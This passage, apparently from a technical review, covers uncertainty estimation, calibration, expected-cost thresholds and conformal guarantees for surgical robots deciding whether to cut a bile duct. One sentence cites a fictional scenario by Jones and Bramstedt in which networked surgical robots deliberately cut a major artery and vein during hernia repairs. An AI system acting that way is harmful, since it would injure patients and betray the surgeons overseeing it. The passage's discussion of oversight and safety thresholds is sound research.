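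Force sensors can show that a grasped structure is stiff or pulses with the heartbeat, which suggests an artery. They are less informative in inflamed tissue, where everything is stiff. Smoke analysis works during electrosurgery, when the current vaporises a little tissue and a mass spectrometer identifies it from the molecules in the smoke. A surgeon can use the result to decide whether to continue along a tumour's edge. On a thin-walled duct, the burn that produces the first sample may itself injure the duct.

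Combining sensors helps less than it would if they failed independently, because some of them fail together. Colour video, fluorescence and hyperspectral imaging all need light to travel between the duct and the camera, and thick inflamed tissue blocks that light.

### How well software recognises the critical view of safety

Because the ducts look so alike, software can instead check whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety, which identifies the cystic duct by elimination. The largest test of this is a competition organised by the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). The organisers collected videos of 1,000 operations from 54 institutions in 24 countries and took the last 90 seconds before clipping from each (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*).

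Three surgeons from a pool of 20 judged each video, marking at five-second intervals whether it met each of the three safety conditions. Thirteen teams trained software on 700 videos, and the organisers ran it on the other 300. At each moment, the software could use only the current and earlier frames, as it would have to in an operation.

The main measure was mean average precision. For each condition, the organisers rank all the test frames by the software's score, highest first, and work down the list. At each frame that truly meets the condition, they calculate precision, the share of frames so far that meet it. The mean of these values is the average precision. For example, if three of five frames meet the condition and the software ranks them first, second and fifth, then

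average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87.

The mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for the three conditions. For each condition, a perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frames that meet the condition. In the SAGES videos, roughly 12% of frames showed only two structures entering the gallbladder, 24% showed the triangle cleared and 14% showed the lower gallbladder separated.

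The best team scored 0.69, which is far above chance but well short of reliable. It scored 0.85 for the cleared triangle, 0.65 for the separated gallbladder, and lowest, at 0.57, for the two structures, the condition that most directly identifies the duct.

Accuracy alone would have hidden this weakness. The same software was right about the two structures in 90% of frames, but a program that always answered "not met" would have been right in about 88%.

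Toh and colleagues' network scored a similar 0.67 on Endoscapes, although the two scores come from different videos and aren't directly comparable. It got this score despite outlining the triangle and cystic plate badly, so a good score for the view is not evidence that the software has located the anatomy. The network also discards useful information by reducing every pixel to its most likely label before judging the three conditions. A pixel that is 51% likely to be cystic duct therefore counts the same as one that is 99% likely.

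The SAGES videos are probably easier than the full range of operations a robot would face. The organisers left out videos in which the surgeon switched to a bail-out procedure because the anatomy was unsafe, and videos without a clear view throughout the last 90 seconds. A measure of doubt would matter most in these excluded cases.

### Too little data or an ambiguous scene

A system can be unsure for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Its training data may have contained too few examples of the anatomy it is seeing, such as an artery that crosses in front of the duct. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more examples would reduce it. Or the image may lack the necessary information because fat covers the junction or blood covers the lens. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it.

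Surgeons face ambiguous scenes too. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) counted 135 SAGES training videos in which one of three raters judged the view sufficient and the other two judged it insufficient.

Ambiguity comes from a particular view, so the robot can often reduce it during the operation by moving the camera, clearing more fat or taking a cholangiogram. A lack of training data is harder to fix mid-operation, because another view of an unfamiliar arterial variant gives the network a second image it can't interpret. A person who knows the variant can help more.

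### Turning a network's output into an estimate of doubt

Most classification networks produce a raw score for each possible label. The softmax function converts these scores into values that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores are 4 for cystic duct, 2 for common bile duct and 0 for cystic artery. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the network's confidence in "cystic duct" is 54.6 / 63 = 87%.

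If all three scores are doubled, the network still chooses the cystic duct, but its confidence rises to 98%. Training tends to push scores up because larger scores for correct answers reduce the training loss even after the network labels the training cases correctly. Temperature scaling corrects the inflated confidence by dividing all the scores by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out cases. Dividing the doubled scores by 2 brings the confidence back to 87% without changing the chosen label.

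Softmax also divides all of the probability among the labels the designer provided. If the image shows an accessory duct that isn't on the list, the network still divides its confidence among the cystic duct, common bile duct and artery.

Good calibration, meaning that confidence matches how often the network is right, is separate from accuracy. Imagine two networks that each label 1,000 ducts and get 950 right:

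| | Calibrated network | Overconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 950 | 950 |
| Labels given with 99% confidence | 900 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 9 | 50 |
| Labels given with 59% confidence | 100 | 0 |
| Errors among them | 41 | 0 |

If a robot cuts whenever its confidence is at least 99%, the calibrated network leads to 9 wrong cuts and leaves 100 ducts for a person to check. The overconfident network leads to 50 wrong cuts and leaves none for a person to check. But calibration isn't enough either, because a network that gave 95% confidence for every duct would be perfectly calibrated here and the robot still couldn't tell which ducts were doubtful.

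In the SAGES competition, the team with the best mean average precision came ninth of 13 for calibration, with a Brier score of 0.058 against the winner's 0.022. The organisers calculated this score by averaging the squared differences between each probability and a target based on surgeons' votes and confidence, which moved towards 0.5 when the surgeons were unsure. The team's probabilities were mostly too low, which is safer than too high for a system that has to confirm the view before a cut. The score measures how closely the software's uncertainty matched the surgeons', which is not quite the same as whether the software was less certain when it was wrong about the anatomy.

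**Deep ensembles.** An ensemble runs several networks on the same image. The designer usually trains them on the same data from different random starting weights, averages their outputs to get the answer and uses the spread to measure doubt. The spread helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose four networks each give a 50% probability that a tube is the cystic duct. There is no spread, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. If two give 99% and two give 1%, the average is still 50%, but the spread is wide because the networks have learned different rules.

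Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, puts numbers on this:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + disagreement.

For the four networks at 50%, this is 1 = 1 + 0. For the divided networks, it is 1 = 0.08 + 0.92, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement, which more training data should reduce.

**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, and designers often use it during training to stop the network relying too heavily on any of them. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on during use and run the same image through many times, with different units off each time. The spread of the answers is the measure of doubt. Training takes less computation than for an ensemble, but switching off units can make the answers less accurate.

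**Distance-based detectors.** These measure how unusual an image is and ignore how confident the network is about it. The designer passes the training images through the network, records the list of internal values *z* that each one produces just before the final layer, and calculates their mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* (how the values vary together) for each label. For a new image, the detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance,

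*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

which counts roughly how many standard deviations the image lies from typical examples. If even the nearest label is further away than a limit set on held-out images, the system treats the image as unfamiliar. This can catch smoke or a strange instrument. It is much less likely to catch a common bile duct that the surgeon has pulled into the usual position of a cystic duct, because that image looks ordinary.

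Uncertainty about position needs another approach. Liang and colleagues' cutting robot keeps several candidate cuts, and their spread measures its uncertainty about where it has cut, but not about which tissue it has cut.

### A robot that foresaw its own failures

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ensemble of five networks could warn of failure early enough for a person to take over. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the commercial robot, to pull ex vivo tissue into a target shape. A depth camera recorded the tissue's surface, each network proposed a movement, and the robot carried out the average. All five networks had learned in simulation from 11,566 examples of a soft box.

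The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken muscle when it had a good grasp and a simple target. It succeeded in 1 of 15 trials when the team gave it poor grasp points, unfamiliar tissue shapes and targets that needed several different movements in sequence. A version with Monte Carlo dropout failed all 10 of its simple trials, so the team continued with the ensemble alone.

Disagreement between the five networks tended to fall more sharply after the first step in successful runs than in failed ones. This change was a useful signal of failure, while the amount of disagreement was a poor one. The team used 30 trials to set thresholds for the change, one for the proposed position and one for the proposed rotation, and then ran 20 trials on chicken and 20 on beef with the same thresholds. The robot needed help in 21 of those 40 trials.

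| Signal that triggers a request | Failures caught, of 21 | Unnecessary requests, in the other 19 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 |
| Either | 20 | 9 |

When the robot used the position signal to request help, and a person finished the task after each request, the failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%. The improvement came from handing the right trials to a person, since the robot was no better at moving tissue. The size of the improvement depends on how many hard trials the team included.

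The rate of missed failures matters most for surgery, but 2 of 21 is such a small sample that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The thresholds also transferred unevenly to a two-armed task. In ten trials, the position signal produced seven requests when only one was necessary, while the rotation signal produced only that one.

To use this method for cutting, a designer would have to measure the signal during the approach. In the existing method, the signal appears only after the robot's first movement. That is harmless when the robot is pulling on chicken, but too late if the movement closes a pair of scissors. Another limitation is that the networks estimate uncertainty about how to move the tissue, so all five could output nearly the same movement towards the wrong duct.

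### Confident errors in unfamiliar hospitals

Distribution shift, a difference between the training cases and the cases the system is used on, can make ensemble members agree on a wrong answer. A network learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training videos. If the surgeons in those videos always pulled the gallbladder the same way, being the tube on the left may predict the cystic duct as reliably as the anatomy does. At a hospital where surgeons pull it differently, the left tube may be the common bile duct. A network that relies on position would then give that tube a high score as the cystic duct, and softmax would turn the score into high confidence. Ensemble members trained on the same videos can learn the same shortcut, so they may not disagree.

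*RobustSurg* (2025), a paper on labelling tissue and instruments in surgical images, notes that many existing methods assume the images they process in use will come from the same distribution as their training data. It lists lighting, complications and the surgeon's expertise among the causes of a shift in that distribution.

The SAGES organisers tested for shift by dividing the 300 test videos into groups, for example by country, camera maker and whether the surgeon used a robot. They discarded each team's worst result as a possible outlier and reported the next lowest. The best team on this measure scored 0.59, down from 0.69 overall. The team with the best overall score fell to 0.58, and its score for the separated gallbladder fell from 0.65 to 0.35. Even the score of a baseline built to cope with new settings fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Alapatt and colleagues found no design or training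 choice reliably linked to robustness.

Some of this drop may be chance, because the groups can be small (only 34 test videos showed robotic surgery) and the lowest of several noisy scores will usually be below the average. But the test was easier than a move to a new hospital system, because the training videos came from 23 of the 24 countries, including nearly everywhere the software was tested. The results are less reassuring for robotic surgery, which appeared in only 47 of the 700 training videos.

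There is less evidence from 2026. Toh and colleagues list validation at several centres as a next step for their network. Moving from recordings to live tissue can be a larger change than moving between hospitals. After such a move, the rabbit robot's phase predictor agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of steps. *AI-Driven Hyperspectral Imaging in Clinical Medicine* describes work on 230 patients, pigs and rats in which the team had to adjust the training data for spectral differences between species. A tissue classifier trained on pigs therefore needs new evidence before anyone trusts its confidence on human tissue.

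Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because a value fitted on one hospital's videos may be wrong for the next. The second hospital can refit the value on its own recordings, but the cases that matter most are scarce. At the usual injury rate, 200 local operations would include about one bile duct injury, which is far too few to show how confident the software is when the anatomy has misled an experienced surgeon.

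## Choosing whether to act, look again, ask or stop

Suppose a robot has its scissors around a duct, and its software gives a well-calibrated 97% chance that this is the cystic duct. Whether 97% is enough to justify cutting depends on how much a wrong cut would harm the patient and how serious the downsides of stopping would be.

### When the odds justify a cut

Let *p* be the probability that the label is right. A correct cut costs nothing, a wrong cut costs *L*, and stopping costs *d*, because the patient then has a longer or less complete operation. On average, cutting costs (1 − *p*)*L*. The robot should cut only if that is less than *d*, which means

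*p* > 1 − *d*/*L*.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*, so the units don't matter. If *L* is 1000 and *d* is 20, a wrong cut is fifty times as bad as stopping and the threshold is 98%. At 97%, the expected loss is 30 from cutting and 20 from stopping, so the robot should stop. These numbers are invented, and the rest of this section uses them.

The rule comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out when a doctor should treat a disease that the patient may not have. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the duct, *B* is *d*, the loss from stopping needlessly, and *H* is *L* − *d*. Substituting these gives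 1 − *d*/*L* again.

Doctors' own thresholds vary widely for the same reason. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria. Because delay can kill, a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. The same doctor would want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lump in the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

A designer can also start from a confidence threshold and use the formula to work out the ratio of harms it implies. A robot that cuts once it is 90% confident treats a wrong cut as ten times as bad as stopping, even if nobody chose that ratio.

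Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harm. A designer could easily do this by recording a wrong cut as an error only if it injured someone, then setting *L* to the average harm of all wrong cuts, including the harmless ones. The harmless cuts would then lower both the error probability and *L*, so the robot would underestimate the expected harm and be too willing to cut.

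### What a second look is worth

The robot usually has a third option, which is to get more information first. Suppose a second look costs 1, catches 90% of wrong structures and raises a false alarm on 5% of right ones. The robot cuts if the look finds nothing wrong and stops otherwise. At 97%, the expected cost has four parts:

- 1 for the look itself
- 0.97 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.97 for stopping when the duct was right
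- 0.03 × 0.90 × 20 = 0.54 for stopping when it was wrong
- 0.03 × 0.10 × 1000 = 3 for wrong cuts that the look missed

The total is about 5.5, compared with 20 for stopping and 30 for cutting at once. Looking is not always the cheapest option, though:

| Probability that the label is right | Cut at once | Look, and cut if nothing is wrong | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | **1** | 2.1 | 20 |
| 98.5% | 15 | **3.8** | 20 |
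| 97% | 30 | **5.5** | 20 |
| 80% | 200 | 25.4 | **20** |

With these numbers, the robot should cut at once if it is more than about 99.8% sure, look again if it is between 85% and 99.8% sure, and stop if it is less than 85% sure. Pauker and Kassirer derived the same two kinds of threshold for diagnostic tests. Being able to look again raises the threshold for cutting at once from 98% to 99.8%, so a robot that is 98.5% sure should check first, even though cutting would be better than stopping.

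Looking again doesn't help at either end of the table because the result can't change the decision. At 80%, a clean look would still leave a 2.6% chance of a wrong cut, so the robot couldn't cut under the 2% limit. At 99.9%, the label would still be 98.2% likely to be right after an alarm, so the robot would cut anyway. A National Academies text makes the same point about an exercise test for heart disease. If an abnormal result puts the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one at 76%, many doctors would not bother with the test. An overconfident network does the most damage in the top row, because an inflated 99.9% makes the robot skip the check that might have caught the mistake.

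The value of a second look depends heavily on how many errors it catches. If the catch rate fell from 90% to below about 41% and everything else stayed the same, looking again would be worse than stopping. Real checks can catch an even smaller share. The misread cholangiograms in Way and colleagues' series amount to a catch rate of 21%, and at that rate the loss from looking again would be almost 26. The catch rate has to be measured on cases where the first label is wrong, because a network that looks again through the same camera will often repeat its mistake.

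After one clean look, the label is 99.7% likely to be right. A second look would be barely worthwhile (2.4 for looking again against 3.2 for cutting), and only if it could catch errors the first one missed. A third look would not be worthwhile.

Asking a surgeon works like looking again, but with a larger loss for each use. After an alarm, the chance that the label is right drops to 64%. Suppose that asking adds a loss of 5 and that the surgeon wrongly rejects 2% of correct ducts. If the surgeon recognises 99% of wrong ducts, the total expected loss from asking is about 16, and asking is better than stopping. If the surgeon recognises only 95%, the total rises to about 30, and the robot should stop without asking. The chance of a wrong duct after an alarm is more than one in three, so even a good surgeon's occasional mistakes add a lot to the expected loss.

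### Why irreversibility makes waiting valuable

Economists have studied a similar choice about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Both papers conclude that people who ignore the chance to learn more will make irreversible choices too readily, even if they are risk-neutral. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying "quasi-option value". According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

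The robot that is 98.5% sure meets all three conditions. If it compares only cutting and stopping, it cuts, with an expected loss of 15. Looking once more before deciding reduces the expected loss to 3.8, so waiting is worth about 11.

Now suppose the robot is placing a clip that a surgeon can remove within a minute, at a loss of 10. With a 98.5% chance of being right, acting at once has an average loss of 0.15, which is less than the loss from looking again. The robot should place the clip and then check it, as long as it checks while the loss from removal is still small.

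Waiting is also worthless if nothing more can be learned. Suppose thick inflamed tissue hides the junction of the ducts, no one can take a cholangiogram, and every further image would look like the last one. Another look would then carry a penalty of 1 and leave the robot with the same choice. It should decide immediately, because delay would only keep the patient under anaesthesia longer.

Henry's result is about people who mistakenly replace an uncertain quantity with its average. A program that keeps only the most likely label makes a cruder version of this mistake. When it reduces "97% cystic duct" to "cystic duct", it discards the 3% chance of error that could justify looking again.

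The economic argument has limits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail under some preferences about spreading benefits over time. The effect is most secure for all-or-nothing choices such as a cut, whereas dissection is a matter of degree and is often how the surgeon learns what is there. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, information arrives while the land stays untouched, but getting information during an operation usually means disturbing the tissue. Even a cholangiogram normally requires a small opening in a duct to inject the dye. A robot should therefore start with the least harmful ways of looking, such as moving the camera or pulling gently on the gallbladder.

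### A robot that chooses its next pull

*Bayesian Retraction Optimization for Tissue Attachment Mapping in Surgical Dissection* (Ho, Thach and colleagues, July 2026) describes a robot that chooses its observations in this way. The robot has to find where a flap of tissue is attached to the surface beneath, so that it knows where to cut. Lifting the flap exposes some of the hidden attachments but can tear others.

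The robot keeps a map that gives each point on the surface a probability of being attached. At the start, the map contains essentially no information. Each cycle then has four steps:

1. The robot lifts part of the tissue, and a depth camera records its shape.
2. Twenty networks label every point as attached, unattached or hidden from view. The software discards the hidden points and uses the other labels as noisy evidence to update the map.
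3. If at least half of a point's 15 nearest neighbours have a probability above 90%, the software marks that point for cutting.
4. The software chooses the next point to expose, and then the way of lifting the tissue that exposes it with the least risk of tearing.

For the fourth step, the team tried three ways of scoring points. The simplest adds twice the uncertainty (the standard deviation) to the estimated probability. A point with a probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.9, which is higher than the 0.84 for a point with a probability of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.02. To limit tearing, the software adds up the attachment probabilities over the area it would lift and picks the fold line with the lowest total.

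The team ran 30 simulated dissections on each of three tissue shapes. All three scoring methods found the attachments better than random pulls did. The map also helped a great deal when the labels were noisy, which matters because only about 34% of the points that individual networks labelled as attached really were.

The decisions to cut were much less reliable than the decisions to look. In simulation, only 55% to 76% of the points marked for cutting lay on a real attachment, depending on the tissue shape. That is well below what a 90% threshold suggests, so these probabilities are too unreliable to use directly in the formula for *p*.

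The team also tested the method on four pieces of chicken breast glued to a surface. The robot pulled on each piece, and the team compared the marked points with the known positions of the glue. The method found every attachment, after one pull in three trials and two in the fourth, but it also marked some points where nothing was attached. For these tests, the team lowered the threshold by hand to 83% because real images made the map less certain.

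Lowering the threshold from 90% to 83% was a reasonable way to get a demonstration working, but it is the wrong response to noise when operating on a patient. It means treating a wrong cut as about six times as bad as stopping, rather than ten times, and a noisier camera doesn't make a wrong cut less harmful. It would be better to pull again, or to recalibrate the probabilities if tests show that they are too low.

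The protection against tearing is also incomplete. The software finds the gentlest way to expose the point it has chosen, but it has no rule against a pull that is still too risky. A surgical version would have to include the chance of tearing in the penalty it assigns to each look, and give up on a point when that penalty is too high.

### What surgeons do when the anatomy is unclear

Surgeons have a similar set of options. The joint guideline on the critical view of safety, published in 2020 by five surgical societies, is Brunt, Deziel and colleagues, in *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-society Practice Guideline*. It covers what to do when the surgeon can't get that view:

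| Surgeon's step | Machine equivalent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before clipping or cutting | Block the clip until a new check passes | Seconds |
| Dissect further | Clear more tissue close to the gallbladder, up to a set limit | Damage near the ducts |
| Take a cholangiogram | Hold still, request one and update *p* | Minutes, and usually a small opening in a duct |
| Call another surgeon | Put the instruments in a safe state and defer the decision | Waiting, if nobody is nearby |
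| Switch to a bail-out procedure | Stop working towards the duct and hand over | A less complete operation |

The recommendation to pause is based only on expert opinion, since the panel found no studies of its effect on injuries. During the pause, surgeons confirm in their own minds that they have the view. For a machine, pausing helps only if new information comes in, because the same network will give the same answer for the same image.

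More dissection often gives the surgeon the required view. Brunt and colleagues cite surgeons who obtained it in 90% to 95% of the operations in which they tried. The rate was only 9% to 16% in the audits cited by Mascagni and colleagues, probably because many surgeons in ordinary practice don't try hard enough. However, when severe inflammation hides the anatomy, the guideline advises keeping out of the hepatocystic triangle. A robot therefore needs a limit on dissection as well as an instruction to continue.

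The panel strongly recommends imaging, in particular a cholangiogram, whenever the anatomy is uncertain or the surgeon suspects an injury. In a Swedish registry of 51,041 operations, using or intending to use a cholangiogram was associated with 56% lower odds of injury in patients with acute inflammation of the gallbladder, but with no difference in patients who had never had such inflammation. This fits the second-look calculation, in which imaging is most useful where the first impression is least reliable. The figures are observational, so differences between surgeons may explain part of the reduction.

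The guideline also suggests a low threshold for calling another surgeon. It matters which surgeon the robot asks, because in one study of 53,632 operations, surgeons with an average of about 21 years in practice caused injuries in 0.14% of cases, compared with 0.47% for those with an average of about 6 years.

If the anatomy is still unclear after these steps, the surgeon can change the plan. The guideline suggests a subtotal cholecystectomy, which removes most of the gallbladder but leaves the part nearest the ducts, so the surgeon doesn't have to dissect there. It makes no recommendation on converting to open surgery because the panel found too little evidence. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder*, from March 2026, also lists draining the gallbladder through a tube and, in extreme cases, abandoning the operation. It describes these choices as "not failures but deliberate, evidence-based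 alternatives".

For these alternatives, *d* is well above zero. In a review of about 1,200 subtotal operations cited by Brunt and colleagues, only 0.08% of patients had a bile duct injury, but 18% had a bile leak and 1.8% needed another operation. A Dutch study compared subtotal removal with complete removal after conversion to open surgery. In the subtotal group, 34% of patients needed further procedures, compared with 18% in the other group, and each group had one bile duct injury.

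*Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico*, from August 2026, reports more favourable results. Patients who had a subtotal operation needed fewer reoperations than patients with a bile duct injury, despite being sicker to begin with. This comparison of *d* with *L* confirms that bailing out is better than cutting the wrong duct, but it doesn't show how often a surgeon should bail out.

SRT-H was trained only to clip and cut, so a robot like it would need a surgeon to perform the bail-out. Stopping could therefore have a smaller downside than it does for a surgeon working alone, because the surgeon who takes over may recognise the anatomy and finish normally. A smaller downside to stopping raises the formula's threshold for cutting. This advantage disappears if the surgeon is in another building.

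### Should a machine be more cautious than this?

Some writers want machines to follow a stricter rule than minimising expected cost. In *The Bot is Up!*, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) apply the precautionary principle, which they summarise as "better safe than sorry". They argue that for now a surgeon must always be able to override the robot, and that the robot should report when it is unsure. They offer an ethical framework but set no threshold.

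Nobody knows *p* accurately in a live patient, but that uncertainty doesn't by itself justify extra caution. If the true figure is equally likely to be 96% or 100%, the expected loss from cutting is 20, the same as at a firm 98%. However, estimates of *p* tend to be too high because networks are often overconfident, so the system should correct *p* before using it.

Another argument is that many people would consider an injury caused by a machine morally worse than an equal amount of suffering spread over many cautious bail-outs. The formula can include this view through the weight Djulbegovic and colleagues add for how heavily a patient counts the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease. If a wrong cut counts five times as much, the threshold rises from 98% to 99.6%. A robot that is 97% sure should still look, and it can cut if the result is clean. If a wrong cut counts ten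 times as much, the threshold is 99.8%, which one clean look can't reach, so the robot should stop without looking unless it has a better test.

Shared software adds a risk that individual surgeons don't pose. In one of Jones and Bramstedt's fictional cases, networked robots deliberately cut a major artery and vein during hernia repairs, endangering more than 50,000 patients. An accidental labelling error could spread in the same way if every hospital installed the same update. Requiring higher confidence before the software acts would help little, because it may assign high confidence to the wrong labels. Limiting how many operations a new version performs before someone reviews the results would help more.

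Precaution goes wrong when it becomes a ban on acting while any chance of lasting harm remains. No label is 100% certain, so the robot would stop every time, at a loss of 20 per patient instead of 5.5. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that the patient still gets the operation because a surgeon makes the cut, so the robot's error rate should be compared with the surgeon's. In the worked example, the robot still cuts the wrong duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations after a second look. Surgeons do about as well, with major bile duct injuries in about 1.5 to 3.6 of every 1,000 operations in the large studies cited by Brunt and colleagues.

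Expected cost, with a corrected *p* and a stated weight on harm, seems the better rule, because other people can check the numbers. At present it leads to much the same practice that Jones and Bramstedt recommend, because nobody has measured such a robot's error rate in patients and handing over to a surgeon already in the room has little downside. The two approaches would lead to different practice if a robot's measured error rate fell below the surgeons', or if no surgeon could take over in time, as with some devices that already act without asking.

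### When neither side is the safe one

Sometimes no option is safe. In a partial nephrectomy, for example, the surgeon removes a kidney tumour and a margin of healthy tissue around it. If the margin is too narrow, cancer may stay behind, and often nobody knows until the laboratory results arrive hours or days later. If it is too wide, the patient permanently loses working kidney.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* measured both sides of this trade-off on hydrogel models of four patients' kidneys. The robot aimed for a 6 mm margin, and a surgeon operated on the same models using whatever margin seemed right. Both removed every tumour completely:

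| | Robot (8 operations) | Surgeon (4 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 6.4 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Closest cut to the tumour, on average | 2.2 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Healthy kidney removed, on average | 11.6 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average time | 12 minutes | under 4 minutes |

The robot kept further from the tumour than the surgeon did but removed more than twice as much healthy kidney, so neither result is simply more cautious. A patient with one working kidney might reasonably prefer the surgeon's margins, while a patient with an aggressive tumour might prefer the robot's.

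Here the designer uses the expected-cost rule to choose a margin width instead of a yes or no. The designer widens the margin until the harm from losing another millimetre of kidney would outweigh the reduced risk of leaving tumour behind. The right width depends on how accurately the robot can locate the tumour, so a better look can save kidney as well as prevent a bad cut.

Scanning again mattered a great deal in the experiment. The robot rescanned the kidney before each cut, and a supervisor either approved each plan or asked for a new scan. Over 77 cuts, the supervisor asked for 20 new plans, seven of them during the deep cuts of a single operation. In a comparison version, the robot scanned once and then assumed that the tumour kept its shape and moved with the gripper. It cut into the tumour in three of four attempts, and the supervisor halted the fourth. Its margins averaged 3.8 mm,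 although it had also aimed for 6 mm.

Repeated scanning roughly doubled the operating time, from 6.5 minutes to 12. The models had no blood supply, so the delay did no harm. In a real operation, surgeons often clamp the kidney's blood vessels during this step, and cutting off the blood for too long can damage the tissue they are trying to save. The arm spent most of the extra time moving between its scanning and cutting positions, and capturing and interpreting each image took less than half a second. The team suggests adding a separate arm for the camera, which would make each scan quicker.

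## Guaranteeing an error rate before the clip or cut

The formula for when to cut requires an accurate probability that the duct is correctly labelled, and a network's confidence score is often a poor estimate of it. A designer can instead run the software on held-out cases known to be unsafe and set a score threshold that few of them pass. The resulting rule has a stated error rate, such as confirming at most 10% of unsafe cases. But that 10% is an average, and the rate can be much higher among some of the cases that matter most.

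### Conformal calibration

Suppose the software watches the video before clipping and gives a higher score the more confident it is that the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. To limit false confirmations to 10%, the designer takes four steps:

1. Collect held-out videos in which the surgeon did not achieve the view, say 99 of them.
2. Score each video and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
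3. Set the threshold at the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *n* is the number of videos, *α* is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 90th score.
4. Confirm a new video only if it scores above the threshold.

If a new unsafe video comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It passes only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance of a false confirmation is 10%. This holds even if the scores are poor. A network that scored videos at random would falsely confirm 10% of the unsafe ones, but it would also confirm only 10% of the safe ones.

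*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the general version, which returns a set of labels. The designer scores each calibration case as one minus the network's confidence in the true label and finds the same kind of cut-off. For a new image, the software lists every label whose confidence is high enough to meet that cut-off, and the list includes the true label at least 90% of the time on average. A robot might be programmed to cut when the list contains only "cystic duct" and to stop when it also contains "common bile duct".

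*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) warns against assuming that a list with only one label is 90% likely to be correct. The 90% applies to all lists together and isn't guaranteed for the lists with one label. With two possible labels, software could meet the target by listing both for 90% of images and only the wrong one for the other 10%. If it cut whenever the list had one label, every cut would be wrong. The paper recommends methods that directly control the error rate among the cases on which the software acts.

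### A guarantee for the threshold in use

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 videos the designer might have collected. Some sets give a strict threshold and others a lenient one, so the true false-confirmation rate would typically be between 7% and 13%, and it would exceed 10% for about 46% of possible sets.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, by Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), points out that the result of a single calibration matters because a hospital would normally calibrate once and then use the same threshold on many patients. They calibrated a classifier of colon tissue to include the true label 90% of the time. With only ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations included it less than 85% of the time. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

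Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a stronger guarantee. The designer chooses *α* as before and also *δ*, the acceptable chance that calibration produces a threshold that breaks the limit. If *R* is the true error rate at the chosen threshold, the guarantee is

P(*R* ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The method tests thresholds one at a time:

1. Start with the strictest threshold and assume that its true error rate is above *α*.
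2. Count the unsafe calibration cases that pass it. Calculate the probability of seeing so few if the true rate were exactly *α*.
3. If that probability is at most *δ*, accept the threshold and try the next, slightly more lenient one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The order of testing matters. If stricter thresholds always have lower error rates, the procedure can go wrong only by accepting the first threshold that is too lenient, and the chance of that is at most *δ*. If a designer tried thresholds in any order and kept whichever passed, each one that was too lenient could pass by luck, and the total chance of error could exceed *δ*.

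With 99 unsafe calibration videos and both *α* and *δ* at 10%, the conformal rule lets nine through and Learn-then-Test lets five through. Learn-then-Test needs the stricter threshold to give 90% confidence that the error rate stays within the limit.

### A test on gallbladder videos

Xiang and colleagues compared these two kinds of rule in November 2026, using the SAGES competition videos. Every second, their software estimates the probability that each of the three safety conditions is met and multiplies the three probabilities. It confirms the view once the product has stayed at or above the threshold for three seconds.

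A video counts as sufficient if a majority of its three raters marked each condition as met. Of the 700 training videos, 495 were insufficient, but 135 of those each had one rater who passed them. Xiang and colleagues call these videos disputed. They suspected that a guarantee on the average error rate would hide a high error rate among the disputed videos.

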